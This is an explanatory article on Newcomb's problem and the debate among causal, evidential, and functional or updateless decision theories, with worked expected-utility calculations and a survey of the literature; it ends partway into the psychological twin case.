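# Functional and updateless decision theory: choosing the output of one's decision procedure

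## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it cannot be sure of the result. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should weigh how good each possible result would be by how likely it is. They disagree about how to judge that likelihood when a choice is evidence about facts it cannot change. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two standard answers. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT) are newer rivals. Their defenders hold that an agent should choose what its decision procedure outputs, or which general rule to follow, instead of weighing a single physical act by itself. Much of the debate among these theories is about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle involving two boxes.

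### Acts, outcomes and expected utility

In a decision problem, the acts are what the agent can do, and the states are the ways the world might be, for all the agent knows. An act and a state together determine an outcome. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and a probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is. Expected utility theorists often interpret probabilities as an individual's degrees of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, though the formalism works equally well with objective chances.

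The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A University of Notre Dame lecture, *Newcomb's problem*, gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $5 on heads and costs $3 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected utility of ½ × $5 + ½ × (−$3) = $1, and declining it has an expected utility of $0, so one should take it. The literature usually treats dollars as utility, which is a simplification because a second million may matter less to someone than the first.

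The coin is an easy case because heads is equally likely whether or not anyone bets on it. But a student's chance of passing an exam usually depends on whether she studies. If she lists "I pass" and "I fail" as her two states, and gives them the same probabilities either way, she will conclude that studying is a waste of time. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz therefore requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. "Independent" could mean either that the act does not affect the state or that it is no evidence about the state. Usually both are true or neither is, but in Newcomb's problem the act is evidence about the state without affecting it.

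### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a version with exact numbers in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the paper that introduced FDT.

An agent faces two boxes. She can see $1,000 in the open box, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has now left, and the agent knows all of this.

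| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's own account gives no percentage for the Being's accuracy. In the version printed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974), he asks the reader to imagine having "enormous confidence" in a Being that has correctly predicted many earlier choices. To close a loophole, he adds that the Being leaves the box empty if it predicts that someone will let a random event decide.

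Nozick was writing about the letters readers sent in response to an earlier column. In the first 148 letters, 89 writers favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Five proposed some way of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that no such predictor could exist.

EDT and CDT both tell the agent to maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares put the common ground in one formula, in which the value of an act *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of

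P(*a* ↪ *o*) × U(*o*).

Here U(*o*) is the utility of the outcome *o*, and P(*a* ↪ *o*) is the probability of *o* supposing the agent does *a*. The theories differ in how they define this probability.

### Evidential decision theory

According to EDT, an agent should choose the act conditional on which expected utility is highest. To suppose that she does *a*, she asks what she would believe about the world if she learned that she had done it, and she uses those beliefs to calculate its expected utility. In symbols, P(*a* ↪ *o*) becomes the ordinary conditional probability P(*o* | *a*), also conditioned on anything else she has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as asking which act would be the best news.

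In Newcomb's problem, learning that she had one-boxed would make the agent 99% confident that the closed box was full. Learning that she had two-boxed would make her 99% confident that it was empty. So:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure at one point, which is a slip. Their own later calculation from the same probabilities gives $990,000, as does Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002).)

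This result would hold even if the predictor were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, one-boxing has an expected value of *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000 + *q* × $1,000. The first is larger whenever *q* is above 0.5005, a threshold that many of Nozick's correspondents worked out themselves.

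An EDT agent's prior, the probabilities she holds before making the relevant observations, has to cover her own acts as well as the boxes. If she starts out certain that she will two-box, one-boxing has probability zero and she cannot condition on it. Yudkowsky and Soares have EDT ignore such acts, so this agent takes both boxes. For any prior on one-boxing strictly between 0 and 1, the expected payoffs remain $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

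### Causal decision theory

CDT is the theory that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The probabilities in the expected utility formula still depend on the act, but in CDT this dependence is causal and not merely evidential, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a precise method for working out what an act would cause, which Yudkowsky and Soares adopt. The method uses the agent's probabilities and a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to her act and to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the closed box, and the box's contents and the act together determine the payoff. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction or to the box. The act correlates with both because the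 predisposition is a common cause of all three.

Pearl calls supposing an act an intervention and writes it do(*a*). The agent sets the act to *a* directly, then recalculates everything that can be reached by following the arrows out of the act, which here is only the payoff. She leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Because she set the act directly, it no longer carries any information about her predisposition, and so none about the prediction.

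Write *p* for her probability that the closed box is full. Since the box is not downstream of the act, *p* is the same in both calculations:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000 for every value of *p*, and a CDT agent takes both boxes.

An agent who can follow this reasoning will expect to two-box and will expect the predictor to have predicted this, so her *p* should be close to 0.01. At that value, CDT and EDT both value two-boxing at $11,000, but they disagree about one-boxing, the act she is not going to perform. CDT values it at $10,000, because the closed box would still very probably be empty if she took it alone, while EDT values it at $990,000.

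CDT is older than Pearl's graphs. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) gives an early version that uses counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would happen if something were the case. Schwarz sets out their rule in *An argument against some causal decision theories*. For each state, the rule multiplies the probability that the state would obtain if one did the act by the utility of the act in that state, then sums the results. Applied to the boxes, this gives the same answer as the graph. Whichever act the agent chose, a full closed box would still be full and an empty one would still be empty, so the probability of "if I did this, the box would be full" is *p* for both acts.

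### The dominance argument for two boxes

One can argue for two-boxing without calculating expected utility. An act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The payoff table shows that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, by $1,000 in each state. As Nozick puts the argument in Gardner's column, the money is either in the second box or it is not, and the situation is already "fixed and determined", so the agent gets more by taking both boxes either way.

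Nozick also imagines that the back of the closed box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week before the choice. He doubts that this changes the problem significantly. The observer would know whether the million was there and, in either case, that taking both boxes yields another $1,000.

David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, argued for taking both boxes in similar terms in *Why Ain'cha Rich*. The million is either already there or not, so the agent has no choice about whether to get it. Lewis was persuaded by the counterfactual that if he took only one box, he would be a thousand dollars poorer than he will be after taking both. He excluded "back-tracking" counterfactuals, in which a different present implies a different past ("if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the million would be there"). Much of the disagreement is about whether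 an agent may use back-tracking counterfactuals when choosing.

Many of Nozick's correspondents replied that dominance arguments are valid only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem the states are not independent, since a full box is far more likely given that the agent one-boxes. Neither act dominates if the table is redrawn with "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as the states, because one-boxing is then better if the predictor is right ($1,000,000 against $1,000) and worse if it is wrong ($0 against $1,001,000).

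Nozick had formulated this restriction in his original essay, but rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is one of two men. The first died in his thirties of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards scholarly life. The second did not carry the gene. The son is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the disease. Choosing graduate school would be evidence that he carries the gene. Should he play baseball instead, to make an early death less likely?

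Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". Who the father was was settled decades ago, and a career in baseball will not change it. The dominance argument for graduate school looks sound even though the states are not probabilistically independent of the acts. Nozick concludes that what matters is whether the acts influence the states, not whether they change our estimate of the states.

That gives a narrower rule, which is to choose the dominant act when the states are *causally* independent of the choice. The Notre Dame lecture tests the rule on a variant in which the choice causes the predictor to have already filled the box. There the rule doesn't apply, and one-boxing is clearly right. In the ordinary version, the choice can't affect the past, so the rule applies and recommends taking both boxes.

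The analogy with the gene is inconclusive, and Nozick warned that whatever makes one case clear and the other difficult might also be a reason to decide them differently. Defenders of FDT later argued that the cases do call for different decisions, because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a gene does not. Nozick also recognized that two-boxers expect the predictor to be right about them. They expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes. Whether that outcome counts against their theory has long been disputed.

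### Precommitments, policies and the newer theories

A precommitment is an arrangement that binds an agent to a later act. A CDT agent who hears about the boxes before the predictor makes its forecast would bind herself to take only one, because doing so would cause a favourable prediction. She would refuse the same arrangement after the forecast, because by then it could only cost her $1,000.

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In the standard problem, the agent sees no evidence about the prediction before she chooses, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. If both boxes were transparent, a policy would have to specify what she does if she sees the million and what she does if she sees an empty box.

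The newer theories grew out of dissatisfaction with both standard ones, and they appeared in quick succession:

- **2009:** Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed UDT, on which an agent acts on the policy that is best by its prior.
- **2010:** Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, set out TDT, which treats a choice as fixing the result of an abstract computation.
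- **2017:** Yudkowsky and Soares, his colleague at the institute, presented FDT as a successor to these ideas.
- **2020:** The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Soares defended FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with decision problems that they thought should be fatal to EDT and CDT alike.

Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge earlier writers with similar ideas, including David Gauthier (1994) and Gary Drescher (2006). UDT, TDT and FDT share the idea that an agent facing a good predictor determines more than her own act, because the prediction and the act both depend on how she reasons.

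## Winning as the test of a decision theory

One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Defenders of TDT, UDT and FDT regard this as strong evidence against CDT. Causal decision theorists have known about it since the 1970s, and they think it shows only that the predictor chose to reward people it expected to one-box.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers used to taunt two-boxers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich* (1981) that two-boxers are not rich because the predictor reserved the riches for the irrational. Gibbard and Harper had already argued in 1978 that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

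Lewis wondered whether one-boxers could accept the moral too. If so, they should be able to imagine a predictor that enriches people for being irrational by the one-boxers' own standard, EDT. So he imagined one that announces it will leave a million only for people it expects to make the choice EDT condemns.

Suppose a predictor leaves a million only for agents who will choose irrationally according to EDT. If one-boxing is irrational, one-boxers find the million and two-boxers don't, so one-boxing is strong evidence of getting the million and EDT recommends it after all. The same contradiction arises if two-boxing is irrational. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, the predictor never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and the choices aren't equal. Since every case leads to a contradiction, a one-boxer can consistently deny that a predictor could reward irrationality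 in this way when the agent knows its policy. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff.

James Joyce gave a fuller version of the two-boxer's answer in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In his example, a psychologist makes the prediction and pays the million into a bank account. Irene refuses the extra $1,000 and gets the million, while Rachel takes it and gets nothing more. Rachel explains that she knew she was the type who takes the money, and that the psychologist knew it too, so she had good reason to think the account was empty and the $1,000 was the most she could get.

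Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type who refuses the $1,000. Rachel admits that she does, but in wishing this she is wishing for Irene's options, which included a million dollars. She still thinks that a person of either type should take the $1,000.

### The ritual of cognition

Yudkowsky quoted this exchange and rejected Rachel's answer in his 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, now collected on the site Read the Sequences. In his version, the predictor is a superintelligence called Omega, which has been right all 100 times so far.

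He compares Omega with two other beings. One rewards people for having a particular gene, whatever they choose. The other rewards people whose brains describe the options in English and pick the last alphabetically, and pays nothing to someone who picks the same option for a different reason. People who miss out on these rewards can fairly complain that no choice of theirs would have helped. But Omega pays anyone it expects to take one box, regardless of how they reach that decision.

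Yudkowsky concludes that a reasoner should not be attached to any particular "ritual of cognition", meaning a method of reasoning that people keep because it seems reasonable, even though its choices predictably lose. He would abandon even his own method, Bayesian probability theory, if its decisions systematically earned less than those of some alternative. He also proposes reversing the usual order of inquiry by first finding out which agents leave with the most money, and then using that to work out what "reasonable" means.

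Yudkowsky holds that a rational person never envies someone else's "mere choices". Rachel may envy a person's genes, but she has no reason to envy Irene's choice, because she could have made it herself. Joyce replies that Rachel envies the contents of the account, which the psychologist settled before she chose. They disagree about whether a correct prediction of an agent's choice is part of what the agent chooses, as Yudkowsky thinks, or part of the agent's circumstances, as Joyce thinks.

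Yudkowsky also describes a version of Newcomb's problem with higher stakes. Your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The open box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the closed box may hold one with a 95% chance. He suggests that you would search hard for an argument that one-boxing is reasonable, and he thinks that someone who wishes for such an argument should change their definition of reasonable. But a two-boxer can respond that the higher stakes also make one-boxing worse if the closed box is empty, because the parent gives up a 20% chance of saving the child.

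Yudkowsky did not intend the essay as a knockdown criticism of CDT, acknowledging that this would require him to present a rival theory, which he had not yet published. He later worried that readers had taken his slogan that rationalists should win to mean that anyone who claimed to be a rationalist should succeed at everything. He meant that people who get the wrong answer cannot excuse themselves by saying that they reasoned properly. If supposedly irrational people systematically and predictably do better, one should reconsider what counts as rational. He suggested "systematized winning" as a better description, under which a lottery winner's luck is not an argument for buying tickets.

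### Fair problems

One can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule does poorly in most situations, but it does very well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow it. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is rigged in the same way.

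Yudkowsky and Soares offer two replies. The first is that we already know alphabetical decision theory is bad, because it gives bad answers almost everywhere else, so we are entitled to explain away its one success. A two-boxer who explains away the one-boxers' success in the same way is assuming that one-boxing is irrational, which is the question in dispute. The second reply, which Yudkowsky had made earlier, is that the alphabet predictor pays people for their decision procedure, while Newcomb's predictor pays them for the act it expects.

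This leads to the idea of a fair problem, in which payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on how she reaches her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares also require that her beliefs be accurate and that only her behaviour in the problem at hand affect the outcome. These conditions exclude a mind-reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to follow EDT. They also exclude one who pays people for being disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem, when they are now facing some other problem. (Lewis's contradiction does not arise here, because the reward is for a choice in a different problem.)

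FDT agents would lose to both mind-readers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, since no theory can beat every other theory in every setting. They claim only that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in fair problems, and that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

They also admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. In their paper, Fiona follows FDT, Carl follows CDT and Eve follows EDT. If the organiser of a game has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, Fiona always loses, while Carl and Eve might win. The punishment depends only on the act, so the game seems to pass the informal test of fairness, yet it is clearly unfair to Fiona.

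Yudkowsky and Soares think one should compare Fiona's result in "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's result in "act differently from Carl". But they do not know how to construct the matching game in general, or whether one always exists. This gap is serious because, without a definition of fairness, a defender of FDT could dismiss any game that FDT agents lose as unfair. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), calls the appeal to fair problems a weak argument when nobody can say which problems are fair or why that class is interesting.

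### Two comparisons from the same boxes

Even in a problem that both sides accept, there is more than one way to compare winnings. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is right about exactly 99% of each group.

| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
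| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

On average, one-boxers get $979,000 more than two-boxers. But among people who faced a full box, two-boxers get $1,000 more, and the same is true among people who faced an empty one. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because 99% of one-boxers faced a full box, compared with only 1% of two-boxers.

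In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), the philosopher Ian Wells argues that to judge who chose well, we should compare agents who had the same opportunities. He uses a variant called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts $1 million in the closed box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month, while green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes far richer, but only because the observer favours blue eyes, and Blue gives up $1,000 each time. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are like Blue. If the predictor uses a brain scan, they are rich because they tend to have the neural property that the predictor rewards.

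Yudkowsky's answer to the case of the being who rewards a gene applies to Bluecomb, since Green could not have got the million by choosing differently. Whether it applies to the brain scan is less clear. The scan is useful to the predictor only because the neural property correlates with a certain choice, but the agent had that property before she chose.

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, challenges the claim that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get rich. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* he compares them with the people in Frankfurt cases. In these examples from the free will debate, someone acts for her own reasons, but a hidden observer would have stepped in if he had foreseen her choosing otherwise. Many philosophers say that she had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this cannot also use missing opportunities to explain why two-boxers are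 poor. One could accept his argument and still defend two-boxing, but would have to say that the person in the Frankfurt case did have the opportunity.

Dmitri Gallow explores how to make the comparison fair in *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Their predictor is 90% reliable, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Chloe objects that the predictor offers Erica more money, and she wants to compare how the two choices would do over the same series of boxes. A two-boxer should expect the closed box to be full one time in ten. Over that series, one-boxing would average $100,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

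Erica answers with another game, in which the predictor leaves $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to choose. It is right 80% of the time. Someone who chooses the black door averages $20, but the white door would have averaged $80 in the same series. The same is true with the doors swapped. Either choice therefore fails Chloe's test, though the player has to open one of the doors.

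After several attempts to repair her test fail, Chloe decides to measure how much money a choice creates or wastes compared with the alternative. Both doors waste $60 by this measure, so both are permissible. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing wastes $1,000 and two-boxing creates $1,000. She compares Erica to someone who inherits a fortune and invests it badly.

But the new measure can favor the choice that earns less. In one game, a player chooses between two envelopes. One holds $20. The other holds $100 if a predictor expects the player to take the $20, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is 90% reliable. People who choose the risky envelope average $10 and waste $10, because they could have had $20. People who choose the safe one get $20 and waste $70, because the other envelope would have averaged $90. Chloe must recommend the risky envelope because it wastes less, even though its takers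 end up with half as much money. Consistently comparing people who face the same contents leads to a theory that is itself disputed.

### Games in which EDT agents end up poorer

Wells thinks wealth is evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities, and he designed a game to meet this condition. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying looks pointless because it doesn't affect the contents.

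A predictor then forecasts whether the player will pay for the box, and controls a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects her to buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise a second coin toss decides.

The player may look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

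Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, she learns that the predictor expected this, and in that case the light could be on only if the box held the cheque. Buying therefore means a certain gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one-third chance of the invoice, for an expected gain of about $2,667, so she buys. If the light is off, taking the box for free would mean a certain loss of $4,000, while buying has an expected loss of about $3,667, so she buys in this case too.

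She can foresee all this. Buying the box every time would lose her $2,000 on average, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free. She loses an average of $1,000 a month. A CDT agent faces the same odds from the coin but doesn't pay the fee, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 a month.

One could object that the EDT agent would do just as well if she could bind herself not to buy. Wells replies that the CDT agent cannot bind herself either, and still does better. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which EDT agents have the same opportunities as CDT agents and end up poorer. He derives four problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also claims to have a case in which CDT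 agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents and do worse.

In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Brian Weatherson (2024) reports a complaint by Ahmed that EDT and CDT agents are not making the same choice at the first stage, because each expects to use their own theory later and so they have different evidence. Weatherson thinks this complaint would also rule out the original argument from riches, since one-boxers in Newcomb's problem expect a full box and two-boxers expect an empty one.

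He adds a game that avoids the complaint. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has reliably predicted her strategy but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. On heads, she gets 40 for Up if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if not, and nothing for Down. On tails, she gets 28 for Up if the demon guesses correctly and 40 if not, and 44 for Down if the demon guesses correctly and nothing if not.

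Everyone says Up on heads. On tails, an EDT agent compares two cases in which the demon has predicted her correctly. If she says Down, the demon can infer tails, and she gets 44. If she says Up, her announcement reveals nothing, the demon guesses at random, and she averages 34. So she says Down, and averages 42 over the whole game. Because she says Up only on heads, the demon can also recognise heads, and she loses the chance of winning 400. Gallow's version of CDT recommends saying Up on tails too, and agents who follow it average 127.

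Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT cannot use the argument from riches against CDT. He does not conclude that Gallow's theory is correct. EDT agents become the richer ones if the prize of 400 is lowered to anything below 60, although neither theory's advice depends on that prize when the coin lands tails. Adam Bales had also argued, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), that the argument does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

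### What "more utility" means

Whether FDT is as successful as Yudkowsky and Soares claim depends on how we measure success. Schwarz makes this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using the example of a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. CDT recommends paying, and among people who have received the demand, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. FDT agents refuse, so they look more successful only if we also count the cases in which they are never blackmailed.

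Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it gets the most utility over its lifetime. But the answer depends on the agent's surroundings, and someone might set out to punish users of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that unfair, but an engineer has to plan for the world the agent will live in. In a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares about others.

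MacAskill collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares use different measures of how well a decision theory does. Sometimes they consider the average result if an agent faces the same problem repeatedly. Elsewhere they mention what theories tend to achieve in practice, expected utility without saying when it is assessed, or how an agent would do in possible worlds other than her own. He thinks they most often mean that the best theory is the one that would bring an agent the most utility over her life if she used it to make decisions.

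If so, he argues, they are comparing different kinds of thing. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but players choose their moves with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are meant to determine which acts are right, as checkmate determines the winner. A theory about which procedure to follow is more like the rules of thumb, and the best procedure for a human would be much cruder than CDT, EDT or FDT, because nobody can do the calculations these theories require all day.

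MacAskill suggests assessing acts and characters separately, both by their causal effects. Taking the $1,000 can then be the right act even if it would be better to be the kind of person who refuses it. This is very close to what Rachel told Irene.

He also answers Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. MacAskill says it depends on what the parent knows. As her parent, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in her boxes. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, since she would then get the extra $1,000. These two hopes match the two comparisons in the table above.

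Abram Demski, then a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that FDT was intended as an umbrella term for a family of theories and was vague partly by design. UDT has a clear standard of success: an agent does best if her policy has the highest expected utility under the decision problem's prior. Demski thinks this standard is well defined for single-player games, though it does not by itself deal with multiple players or logical uncertainty.

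MacAskill had seen this suggestion in a draft comment and offered a counterexample. Suppose my prior was that I prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but I have since tasted both and found that I prefer hummus. By my prior, avocado has the higher expected utility, but I should obviously choose hummus.

Demski answers that the prior is for evaluating policies, and a policy can respond to what one learns. "Choose whichever I turn out to like" has higher expected utility under the prior than "choose avocado no matter what". In this case, following the best policy gives the same result as updating on the evidence. The results differ when a predictor's forecast of how I would respond to an observation affects whether I make that observation. This happens in MacAskill's Bomb case, where FDT recommends accepting a certain and terrible loss.

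Demski also asks anyone who describes a decision problem to have in mind a way of predictably putting agents into it, which he calls the "construction". One then judges agents by how they do across everything the construction might produce. In Newcomb's problem, the construction includes the predictor's forecast. Judged before the forecast is made, one-boxing is clearly the better policy. CDT agents would agree, but they deny that this earlier judgement should govern what they do once the boxes are in front of them.

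An agent who meets Demski's standard would also do well in the two games where EDT does poorly, though neither Wells nor Weatherson makes this point. The player in Wells's game cannot change what is in the box, so the best policy is never to pay, which earns the same $1,000 a month that CDT agents earn. In Weatherson's game, the best policy is to say Up on both heads and tails if the large prize is above 60, and Up on heads but Down on tails if it is below 60. This policy gives the agent the higher of the two averages in either version.

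Weatherson recognises that his argument does not apply to theories of this kind. The argument from riches compares theories by how good it would have been to adopt them at the outset. He thinks this comparison is inappropriate for theories such as EDT and CDT, under which a choice is judged only by what can still follow from it. Levinstein and Soares do not accept that restriction. His objection to them concerns agents who know that a usually reliable predictor has made a mistake.

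## Choosing the output of a decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares ask an FDT agent to think of her reasoning as computing a decision function, a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She asks which output of that function would have the best result, whereas a CDT agent compares acts by their effects.

The difference from CDT matters when something else in the world, such as a good predictor, computes the same function or contains an accurate model of it. An agent who imagines the function returning a different output should imagine the prediction changing along with her act.

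### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. The calculators may have different designs, and they don't send each other signals. But if one displays 7336, you can be almost certain that the other will too. The remaining doubt comes from possible faults, such as a cosmic ray hitting a circuit.

The displays have what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two events are related in this way when both compute or represent the same function and both would differ if its output were different. A predictor with a good model of an agent is like the second calculator. An imperfect model weakens the connection but doesn't remove it.

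Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, she would have written something different had the display been different. A coincidental match between two things doesn't make one depend on the other. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would have left the Tokyo calculator pink.

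Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the calculators' agreement doesn't require a common cause, such as the history that all calculators on Earth share to some extent. They imagine that humans and aliens on different sides of the universe discovered arithmetic independently. Human and alien calculators would also agree, and it would be odd to call the reason causal.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe a case, much like Wells's Bluecomb, in which the prediction does not depend on the output of the agent's decision function. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this will take both boxes, since her eyes would be blue whatever her function returned.

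Instead of copying the agent's reasoning, a predictor might look up her future location in an appointment book. Levinstein and Soares argue that if the book is reliable, it lists Damascus because her decision procedure returns "stay in Damascus". But reliability alone doesn't establish this dependence, since the eye-colour predictor is also right about 99% of blue-eyed people. The forecast must also be one that would have been different if the decision procedure had returned something else, and nobody has a general method for determining that.

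### The calculation

An FDT agent makes a decision in four steps:

1. She starts with a model of the world, made up of her probabilities *P* and a graph *G*. The model has variables for mathematical facts as well as physical ones. One of them, which we can call *F*, stands for what FDT outputs when given *P*, *G* and her observations *x*.
2. In the graph, arrows run from *F* to whatever depends on it. Her own act is always one of these things, and a twin's act or a predictor's forecast may be another.
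3. For each act *a* that she could choose, she uses Pearl's do operation to set *F* to *a*, which changes only what depends on *F*.
4. She works out the expected utility of each resulting scenario and performs the act with the highest.

If V is the utility of the outcome and E is an expected value, CDT and FDT tell the agent to choose the *a* that maximises:

- **CDT:** E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
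- **FDT:** E(V | do(*F* = *a*))

An FDT agent intervenes on a variable for her decision function's output, rather than on one for her physical action, as a CDT agent does. Levinstein and Soares put this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." An FDT agent still uses the theory to decide which act to perform, not which algorithm to have.

The formulas also treat observations differently. A CDT agent conditions on what she has seen, while an FDT agent uses what she has seen to identify the right variable *F*, because the same function may return different acts for different observations. This difference matters in problems like the one with two transparent boxes, where the agent learns something about the prediction before choosing.

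In most everyday decisions, such as whether to bet on a fair coin, all three theories recommend the same act. Their recommendations can differ only if something correlates with the agent's act without being an effect of it.

The procedure isn't circular, even though the agent's model includes a variable for the result of the calculation she is performing. She only needs to name the result, not know its value, just as a student can write "let *y* be the answer" before solving the problem.

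A second worry is that a model containing a complete description of itself would have to be infinitely large. The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, proved in 1938, removes this worry by showing how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves and can use those representations. Programmers use the same technique, known as quining, to write programs that print their own code.

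The graph is a more serious problem. Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, so Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct graph. They also need her to suppose that a function returns something it doesn't, which is a mathematical falsehood. In the cases below, both sides can agree on what she is meant to imagine, even without a theory of how such suppositions work.

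### What FDT took from TDT

The idea of treating a choice as fixing the result of an abstract computation comes from Yudkowsky's TDT. FDT keeps this idea but changes how the agent responds to evidence. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, TDT "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". A TDT agent updates her beliefs on what she has seen before comparing the possible outputs. An FDT agent compares them without this update.

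FDT follows Dai's UDT on this point, and MIRI says that FDT generalises UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent compares whole policies, but they use the simpler version above in their paper because the two versions give the same answers on every problem they discuss. The change from TDT makes no difference in the next three cases, since the agent sees nothing that reveals the prediction.

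### The psychological twin

An agent and her psychological twin are in separate rooms, and each must either cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, but both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations. The agent's winnings are as follows, and the twin's are the mirror image.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

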